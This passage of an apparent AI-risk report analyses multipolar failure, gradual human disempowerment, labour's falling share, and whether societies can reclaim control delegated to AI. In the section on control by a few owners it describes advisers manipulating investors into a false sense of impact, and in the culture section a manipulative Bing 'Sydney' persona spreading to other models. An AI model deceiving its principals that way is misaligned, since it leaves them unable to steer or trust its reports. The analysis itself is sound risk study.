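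Critch gave another reason to think that loyal AI might not be enough. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values, one of which contains a business culture that cares only about growth. This culture makes its society more productive, so the other society copies it or invests in it. The parts of both societies devoted to growth then cooperate easily, because growth is simpler to agree on than human values.

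Christiano asked for a concrete case. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition would not favour it. Critch answered that automated firms could negotiate better and might, for example, charge each other lower prices when both would benefit. But firms that care about people could make the same deals, so this doesn't explain why firms that don't would win.

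Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders of the United States and China would learn that unregulated competition was about to kill them along with everyone else. These powers are strong enough to restrain companies and smaller states, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman accepted that they might still knowingly take enormous risks. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

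Advisers can also be honest and wrong. One participant described military AI systems that recommend automatic retaliation in good faith, persuade their leaders to adopt it, and start a war that neither side wanted. Shulman replied that AI capable enough to be given that authority should be able to foresee the danger. His argument is persuasive for threats that would kill the people in charge, but less so for a slow loss of influence in a prosperous society, where advisers would have no imminent disaster to report.

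Rohin Shah compared the Production Web with Christiano's 2021 story and concluded that both require a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. He thought the stories would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either failure. He guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, but thought this mattered less than which problem interested them. Critch welcomed that view, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* similarly treats changing individual systems and reducing competitive pressure as complementary.

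### A hundred users with loyal advisers

Shah was judging stories that end in catastrophe, but a failure of coordination can make people worse off even if every AI system is perfectly loyal. Suppose 100 users each have an AI service that humans oversee. A user who removes the oversight gains 3 because the service works faster, but every user, including that one, loses 0.1. The loss might come from the market they all trade in becoming harder to understand.

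If $n$ other users have already removed oversight, a user who keeps it ends up with $-0.1n$. A user who removes it ends up with

$$3 - 0.1(n+1) = -0.1n + 2.9.$$

Removing oversight therefore leaves a user 2.9 better off, whatever the others do, and a loyal adviser will recommend it. When all 100 users follow this advice, each ends up with $3 - 100 \times 0.1 = -7$. If nobody had removed oversight, each would have had 0. No adviser has deceived its user or made a mistake, since a single user who refused while the other 99 removed oversight would have ended up with −9.9.

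Once more than 30 users have removed oversight, even those users are worse off than if nobody had, but every adviser still recommends removal to the remaining users. Although each user completely controls its own service, none has any control over the result they all care about, so a user who wants everyone to keep oversight can't make that happen.

The example depends on a harm that is small for each person but large in total. If the harm to each person were below 0.03 instead of 0.1, all 100 users would be better off if they all removed oversight, and the advisers' recommendation would be good for the group as well.

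### Negotiating a way out

Each loyal adviser could go beyond that recommendation by telling its user that all the users are heading for −7 and proposing a binding agreement. Everyone would keep oversight, inspectors would check compliance, and anyone who broke the agreement would face a penalty of more than 2.9. All 100 users would end up with 0. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in the discussion with Critch that people whose AI is loyal can ask it to design systems that cooperate, so solving alignment for each user might largely solve cooperation too.

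AI services could exchange drafts and test them for loopholes far faster than lawyers can. But faster negotiation doesn't remove the temptation to stay out of the agreement. If 99 users sign and one refuses, the one who refuses gets 2.9 and the others get −0.1 each. A rule that the agreement takes effect only when all 100 have signed would remove this temptation, but it would let any user block the deal or demand a payment.

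A partial agreement can still help. If 31 users keep oversight and the other 69 remove it, the 31 end up with −6.9, slightly better than −7, while the 69 end up with −3.9. As more users join, everyone does better. Members can also pay others to join. When only one user is still outside, its decision leaves the other 99 worse off by a total of 9.9 and itself better off by 2.9. If each of the 99 pays it 0.04, it receives 3.96 for joining, and everyone is better off. But other users may then refuse to join until they are offered similar payments.

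Inspectors would also have to detect users who keep their human overseers in name only. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes "structured transparency", which would reveal particular facts while keeping others secret. His tools include automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors can ask and when, and permissions that require several parties to consent. An inspector might use them to confirm that overseers regularly stop bad decisions, without learning a company's trade secrets.

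Competition law may also obstruct such agreements, and Critch mentions it as one reason why boards fail to reach them. The law exists for a good reason, since services that can negotiate an agreement on oversight can also negotiate one on prices. People outside the group of 100 would have no adviser in the negotiations, so regulators would need to distinguish agreements that protect the public from those that exploit it.

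Drexler expects AI to make agreement more attractive because it could create so much wealth that shares would matter less. He assumes that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Suppose two equal powers expect total wealth to grow a thousandfold. If they share it equally, each becomes 1,000 times richer, a gain in value of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. A power that takes 90% becomes 1,800 times richer, a gain of about 7.5. If a power that tries to take 90% and fails ends up no richer than today, sharing is better whenever the chance of failure is above roughly 8%, since $6.9/7.5 \approx 0.92$.

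This is a good argument against a dangerous race for dominance, but Drexler says it applies to a single large move, not to a series of small steps. Companies that remove human oversight one job at a time are taking small steps. Each step offers a modest gain and little visible risk, so the prospect of great wealth gives them much less reason to negotiate.

### Control by a few owners

Coordination is easier when fewer people make the decisions. Suppose one owner runs $k$ of the 100 services and bears all the losses that fall on them. The owner still gains 3 by removing oversight from one service, but now loses $0.1k$. An owner with more than 30 services is therefore worse off removing oversight and will keep it without any agreement. Three owners with about 33 services each would avoid the problem. Shulman's hope that a few governments could restrain AI relies partly on the same effect.

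This works only if the owners bear the harm themselves. If they collect the gain of 3 while the harm falls on their customers, they will remove all the oversight, and the customers will have no say. Concentration can therefore solve the coordination problem for those in control while leaving everyone else worse off.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a similar difficulty as a dilemma about AGI. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would give the people who control it unparalleled power, and plausibly no human could be trusted with that much. The dilemma is less severe for AI services if many people own them and laws limit what each owner can do. But most of today's services run on general models from a few companies, so a large number of services doesn't guarantee many independent owners.

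Obedience is also ambiguous when a service has both a user and an owner. A personal agent that looks for cheap insurance could favour insurers that pay its maker a commission. The user might still get a reasonable policy, and the agent would be doing what its maker intended. Users have some protection if they can switch to a competitor or complain to a regulator. Without that protection, a service that obeys its owner can seem to obey its user only because the two happen to want the same thing.

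Even the owners might not keep control for long. Christiano expects that investors will own increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, while advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The advisers would be optimising the investors' impression of having an impact, which is only a proxy for the impact itself. A few people could therefore own all the shares and give all the orders, yet understand too little to steer the future.

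### What researchers have said about these scenarios

In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. They assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". One scenario was Christiano's account of AI that pursues easily measured goals until humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. Others included influence-seeking AI systems and a war that AI made worse. On average, respondents considered the scenarios roughly equally likely. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, but it shows that these researchers already took seriously dangers other than a single power-seeking agent.

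*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts rated how severe AI risks would be by 2030, both under business as usual and with "pragmatic mitigations". The risks included competitive dynamics, where a race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, and the centralisation of power among those who own or can use powerful AI.

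For dangerous AI capabilities, the experts gave an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval: 16.9% to 26.4%). That category combines malicious use, misaligned AI and malfunctions, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that obedient services will cause humans to lose control. According to the study, its brief description of the mitigations may also have led experts to imagine different policies. Two experts could therefore give the same estimate while disagreeing about whether better alignment or better coordination would reduce the risk more.

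## Human influence that rests on human work being needed

Companies and governments have to take notice of people partly because they can't run without them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers can disobey orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this source of influence even if every AI system did what its users asked. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

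1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will remove much of that need.
3. Formal rights, such as votes and property, won't be enough to keep institutions serving people.
4. A loss of influence in one domain weakens people's defences in the others.
5. People could therefore permanently lose their influence over the institutions that shape their future.

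People influence institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need their labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Competition would push organisations to replace people, as in Critch's stories, but Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on what people lose afterwards. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, which would already be a loss of their ability to steer the future. In the worse one, they can't secure food or basic freedoms, and humanity may die out.

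### The economy

A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by helping to supply it. The customer can pay mainly because they do useful work too. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show how earning and spending keep the economy working for people. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP in the United States.

If AI did most of the work, most of the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would shift toward serving those owners. This would matter even if people didn't get poorer. If household spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, its share of the economy would fall from 70% to 14%, and most firms would be supplying customers other than households.

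People would also lose ways to deliberately pressure firms. A strike achieves little against an employer that can replace the strikers with AI, and an industry that many people refuse to work in could use machines instead. This loss could start before AI is good enough to replace workers. Students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill that they expect machines to acquire soon, so people become less skilled and AI becomes more attractive. Myerson adds that workers with new skills can demand higher wages, which gives firms another reason to spend their training budgets on AI.

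### Falling shares and falling wages

*Labour's share* is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It can fall while wages rise if other income grows faster.

*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power expands, computers take over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some other work. A person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Since computing power keeps growing and the workforce doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

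A small model shows how wages might behave on the way there. An economy has ten machines for every worker, and its output is the geometric average of the work done on many equally important tasks. Machines can do a share $a$ of the tasks, and do them as well as people. The wage is then

$$w = \left(\frac{10(1-a)}{a}\right)^{a}$$

until machines can do about 91% of tasks. Beyond that point, people and machines compete directly and the wage stays at 1.

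| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 80% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 70% | 9.2 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages triple at first because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Then too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages fall back to where they started. If the number of machines later rises to 100 per worker, output per worker reaches 101 while the wage stays at 1, so labour's share of output drops below 1%. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar curve, inspired by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete.

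In this model, workers end up no poorer than they began, and people who own machines do very well. But the model leaves out scarce resources such as land and energy. If AI companies bid up the prices of these resources, the same wage will buy less food and housing. Kulveit and colleagues think this is one way people could become unable to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

### Labour's share in the United States

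American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). In FRED's official annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income*, the share was 49.5% in 1929, peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and had fallen to 51.7% by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. It was 51.9% in 2024. Most of the decline since 1970 therefore came before generative AI. The latest drop is fast, at more than two percentage points in under two years, though it compares one quarter with a full year.

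Another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 63.9% in early 2000, as Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* notes, to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest level since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also reports that hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. On average, then, American workers' hourly pay rose even as their share of the total fell.

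AI can't explain all of the fall in labour's share of income. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) reports that hourly pay rose only 33% between 1980 and 2025, while productivity rose more than 90%. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable firms. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI. AI may also have lowered labour's share without replacing any workers, since chipmakers can earn enormous profits with relatively few employees.

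Shareholders did not simply receive the share of income that workers lost. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, compares early 2015 with early 2026. Wages and salaries grew by 68%, taxes on production and imports by 87%, and rental income, which includes a notional rent for people who own their homes, by 92%. Dividends and interest grew by only 52%, while the profits that companies kept grew by 168%. These figures fairly correct claims about who has been receiving the money, but they are less reassuring about influence, because retained profits still belong to shareholders and companies can use them to automate.

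### The state

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to depend on their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Agustina Paglayan, who argues that states often built school systems to teach obedience after outbreaks of mass violence. Her account still fits the first premise, since those rulers also acted because they couldn't ignore the population.

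AI could reduce governments' dependence on their citizens by changing where taxes come from. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose less revenue by neglecting its citizens' education and health. AI could also replace soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated forces might not refuse such orders, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

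Citizens might not notice much at first. Crime could fall, public services could improve, and elections would continue. Politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until citizens could no longer understand the law without AI help.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, government will always need some human officials, who could refuse orders. But a ruler who once needed 100,000 officials and soldiers to cooperate might need only a few hundred, and could choose them for their loyalty.

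### States that live on oil

Some governments already rely largely on revenue that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as an example of how AI revenue might affect politics. Untaxed citizens take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

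In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, even outside the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that relying on oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to keep more of the profits.

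David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark found in a 2014 study that dependence on resource revenue makes dictatorships less likely to become democratic but has no appreciable effect on countries that are already democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. Alaska has no state income tax and has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Politicians who cut the dividend have faced strong opposition from voters.

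The oil evidence therefore suggests that established democracies can survive on money their citizens didn't earn. However, even the richest oil state needs human nurses and guards, whereas AI might replace them too. Another difference is that governments often own the oil, but AI profits go first to companies, which could use them to gain influence over the government.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices, values and art. They treat ideas as things that spread by being copied, and until recently people had to do the copying. An ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to run out of followers, or its community lost out to healthier ones. This limited how far terrible ideas could spread, though it did not prevent them.

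AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural works, so ideas could spread because machines handle them well, regardless of their effect on people. One early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that ideas can spread without human interest, but its behaviour did reach other models without anyone planning it.

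Even if human taste still decides what succeeds, AI could produce new temptations faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took years to learn to deal with spam and addictive games. Human culture might also thrive and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools and reach wide audiences while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

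This part of the thesis is the hardest to test because culture shapes what people want. If AI companions slowly changed people's values, surveys might record growing satisfaction.

### How losses spread

A company that profits from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades. This can weaken the checks that people often expect these domains to place on one another, with the state regulating companies and public opinion restraining the state.

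Some remedies shift the problem elsewhere instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would make the state more vulnerable to whoever can sway public opinion.

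The tobacco example also shows the limits of this premise. Despite the industry's money, governments eventually restricted smoking, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12%. That took half a century and depended on independent scientists, courts and journalists whom the industry couldn't replace.

### Property and votes

People who own shares in AI companies wouldn't need jobs, and Christiano's loyal automated firms would keep paying their owners. But the poorer half of American households hold only about 1% of the country's shares.

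Owners can also lose influence over time. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position. Owners who spend their returns fall behind those who reinvest them. If AI investments return 20% a year and a family spends half of that, its wealth grows by 10% a year. After 20 years it is almost seven times richer, but its wealth has fallen by more than 80% relative to that of investors who reinvested everything. Most people would accept that outcome. The bigger danger is that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

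Votes may continue to give people influence after their work is no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that rights can protect people whose work nobody needs. However, pensioners live among workers who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the state needs those workers. There has not yet been a democracy that needed hardly any of its voters' work.

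Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to lose less by restricting people's rights. Politicians would not necessarily want to restrict them, because as long as elections are fair, politicians have to please voters to win, however little those voters produce. But if a leader decided to stop holding fair elections, the people who might once have prevented it by striking or refusing orders would have less power to do so.

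### Better-informed citizens

AI could also strengthen citizens. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker possibility closer to Orwell's *1984*. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster systems.

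Such help would improve people's understanding, which is one of the conditions for steering. It would do less to make institutions respond, because a citizen who can prove that a minister lied still needs some way to remove the minister. AI could help with that too by making it easier to find allies and organise a campaign, if the companies running the agents don't interfere.

### Early resistance

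Jedlička, who criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, thinks people could resist AI early because they act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail, and widespread fear of AI could likewise change the course of AI before it can do what people fear. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a camp that defends it, and people harmed by AI to form a camp that opposes it. The opponents may be stronger than earlier opponents of machines, because they would include many skilled professionals who know how to organise. Personal attachment could add to the conflict, since some people may come to defend machines they love while others resent machines that limit their choices. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with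 robots that couldn't talk and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away.

His historical examples give mixed support. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, but the British government sent soldiers against them and the machines spread. American screenwriters, however, won rules on the use of AI after a long strike in 2023. They won because studios needed scripts, and AI could take away that kind of influence. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers still need people. In the small model, this is also when wages are rising and people have the least reason to complain.

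However, Americans haven't waited for wages to fall before reacting. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* finds growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision in the 2026 midterm elections.

Jedlička also doubs that disempowerment would be global, because countries have such different institutions. The European Union may cope better with job losses than the United States because it protects workers more. Other countries could learn from the first to get into trouble. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which give up some of AI's benefits to protect human influence may fall behind, so that the most powerful economies are those where citizens have the least power. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that a long gradual decline might come before any revolt. His critique is a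 good reason to doubt that human influence would decline steadily worldwide, but it does little to challenge the first two premises.

### Concentrated power and local institutions

Myerson worries that a few people could keep power over everyone else well before AI can do all work. He starts from a division that the Covid-19 pandemic made obvious, between "networkers", who could work from home, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present to look after people and things. In the twentieth century, better communications created a large, educated middle class of networkers, which Myerson thinks may have helped democracy spread. By replacing networkers, AI could push people back towards caretaking. Their work would still be needed, but few of them would have any say in how large organisations used their resources.

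Myerson fears that this concentration of power could undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. His earlier research on federalism suggests that local government might help, because politicians who run a town or province well can build a reputation and then challenge national leaders. Voters then have alternatives they can trust.

In *AI Needs a Grange*, Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026) also want local communities to make the important decisions that affect their lives, and they take the American agrarian movement as their model. The Grange, a farmers' organisation founded in 1867, helped win state laws limiting what railways and grain warehouses could charge. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't regulate railway traffic that crossed their borders, so only the national government could complete the reform that local pressure had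 started. Congress created a federal commission the following year.

The farmers had votes, and the railways needed their freight. Communities have some similar leverage today, because AI companies need land, electricity and planning permission for their data centres. That leverage is strongest before a company builds, but the company can often look for a more welcoming town. Myerson also thinks the countries that adopt AI first need to be the most cautious, because they can't learn from anyone else's experience.

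### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly. They suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of new laws, and AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital. Such figures could give an earlier warning than wages, which may rise for years while people's influence declines.

Governments could also limit AI's role by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or restricting AI ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading rules that prevent more profit.

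Taxes can replace lost income more easily than lost influence. If labour's share of income fell to 10% and a country wanted workers to receive half, it would have to transfer 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points to them, or about 44% of all other income. Myerson proposes taxing AI to subsidise education, so that people keep investing in their own abilities. He thinks this would matter most in places that lose so many jobs that children grow up without seeing adults in jobs they could do themselves one day. Under either policy, people would depend on the government that collected the tax.

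Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on yearly budgets, and the shares could carry votes. But poorer owners may sell their shares, as happened when Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992. Many sold them cheaply, and ownership of industry soon became concentrated. A fund that held the shares for everyone would avoid this, but its managers would cast the votes.

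Kulveit and colleagues also propose making democratic processes faster and more representative, but a country can go further and require human participation by law. Where a conviction requires a jury, the state has to persuade ordinary citizens before it can punish anyone. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped others escape from slavery. Laws could similarly reserve key posts in the courts, police and army for humans. This would cost much less than keeping humans in every job, and it would preserve their power to refuse to cooperate. A government could repeal such laws, so people would need to pass them and make them hard to change while people still had other ways to defend them.

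Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also see no convincing account yet of how societies could use very capable AI and keep meaningful human influence. They wrote this in January 2025, and the later proposals by Myerson and by Lehrer and de Quesada Covey don't overturn their judgement. Taxes, shared ownership and reserved posts could protect people while AI does much of the work but institutions still need humans for the rest. None of these proposals explains what would make a government keep those protections once it no longer needed people.

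## Whether delegated control can be taken back

People who hand decisions to AI services can still steer the future if they can take those decisions back. If a country let AI run its hospitals for thirty years, disliked the results and returned to human management, it would have lost some of its ability to steer, but only temporarily. If it couldn't return, every later generation would inherit the loss. A society that can take decisions back may therefore be safer than one that delegates less but can't.

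Taking control back has four requirements:

1. People notice that something is wrong.
2. Enough of them agree to act.
3. They have the legal and technical means to withdraw the AI.
4. They can survive the interruption until something else takes over.

Even professionals who use a system every day may not notice a problem with it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they didn't see the program's overall record.

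It is hard to get people to agree to withdraw AI when it does the job better. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. Anyone who wanted to withdraw it because of a general worry about dependence would have to persuade women to accept screening that finds fewer cancers.

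People may also agree to take back control but find that they have given up the means to do so. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to private investors for 75 years, and it has to compensate them when it takes metered spaces out of use. A city could sign a similar contract for AI services. A screening programme that cut its staff to match the lower workload would fail the last requirement, because going back would take about 79% more reading time than the remaining staff had.

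If people had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, they would meet all four only about 66% of the time.

### Lost skills

Doctors have provided the most direct evidence on whether people lose skills by using AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% afterwards.

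The AI may not have caused the fall. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the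 trial can't rule out a moderate loss.

Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would make delegated control easier to take back, since people could recover their skills by doing the work themselves again. But the doctors in both studies had experience of colonoscopy without AI, and people who had never worked without it might have much more to learn.

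### Lost knowledge and tightly coupled systems

An organisation can also lose the ability to repeat a process that none of its workers fully understood. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads. The factory had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all of the experts had left. Learning to make the material again cost nearly $70 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that their cleaner modern process removed. The original makers hadn't known that it mattered. A company whose AI services had adjusted thousands of settings over many years could similarly end up running a plant without anyone knowing why it works.

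The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems are hard to interrupt. In complex systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and in tightly coupled systems, each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in systems with both properties, even if such accidents are rare. Chin applies this theory to AI and gives the example of a highly optimised supply chain, where a minor disruption can cause a collapse even though every part seems to work as intended.

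Withdrawing an AI service is itself a disturbance, and it is riskier in tightly coupled systems, which leave little slack for interruptions. A university department can go without its software for a week and catch up later, but a pilot must take over as soon as the autopilot disconnects. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew reacted wrongly. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The five-second trading pause during the 2010 market crash was safe because markets can tolerate such a short interruption.

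In November 2026, technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration disrupted email, banking and flights. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) also calls a connection unlikely, but suggests that the weaknesses behind the outages may be related. AI's known role is indirect. It finds security flaws that companies rush to fix, and the fixes can cause new faults.

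The outages were disruptive, but aircraft can wait on the ground and most email can wait until the next day. Delays are harder to tolerate with electricity, because supply has to match demand from one second to the next.

### Entanglement with essential systems

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that essential systems could become impossible to disentangle from AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps and a conclusion:

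1. Companies and armies that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do.
2. AI-run operations become so fast and complex that people need still more AI to keep up.
3. People lose the skills they would need to take over again.
4. Stopping the AI would cut off people's livelihoods, so the cost of switching it off becomes prohibitive.
5. Humans therefore lose effective control, although no AI has seized it.

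The paper supports these steps with reasoning rather than data. It draws a comparison with power grids, which societies can't shut off without immense harm. But people have changed power grids a great deal while depending on them. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, without having to shut off the grid. People can depend completely on a system and still decide how it works, as long as they can replace it piece by piece.

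Replacing AI services takes people who understand how they fit together, and some services are built into systems that are hard to change. In a passage on cyberattacks, Hendrycks and colleagues note that critical infrastructure can go years or even decades without software updates. Some systems can't stop long enough for an update, some need old software to work with other equipment, and some run software whose developers have gone out of business. An owner who can't interrupt a system to install an update will struggle even more to replace an AI service inside it.

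*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes that states deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and it argues that such sabotage would be relatively easy. AI could therefore remain easy to disable long after people could no longer bear to do without it.

### A power company that can last three days

Suppose a power company can run for three days without its AI services but needs 18 months to retrain enough operators to replace them. Let $w$ be the warning time during which it can safely keep using the AI, $e$ the time it can run without AI, and $r$ the time it needs to put a replacement in place. It can withdraw without a blackout if

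$$w + e \geq r.$$

Eighteen months is about 548 days, so the company needs about 545 days' warning. It might get that much warning if its supplier were slowly raising prices. If engineers discovered today that someone had tampered with the AI, the company would have none. The board would have every right to switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout starting on the fourth day, and leaving it on would mean relying on a system the board couldn't trust.

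Two investments together would give the board a real choice about whether to keep its current AI system. The first is a reserve crew of 60 people who can keep power going to hospitals and water pumps, and to households in turns, for 30 days. The second is a contract with another AI supplier that has already tested its system on the company's grid and can take over in 21 days. The company could then switch off the current system immediately, rely on the crew until the replacement was ready, and spend the next 18 months retraining its operators.

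The company needs both the second supplier and the crew. Without the crew, the second supplier would arrive 18 days after the company's three days had run out, and the crew would be exhausted long before the retraining was complete if no second supplier took over. The plan also assumes that the second system doesn't share the fault. If it ran on a similar model and had the same fault, the crew would have to last the full 18 months, which would take many more people.

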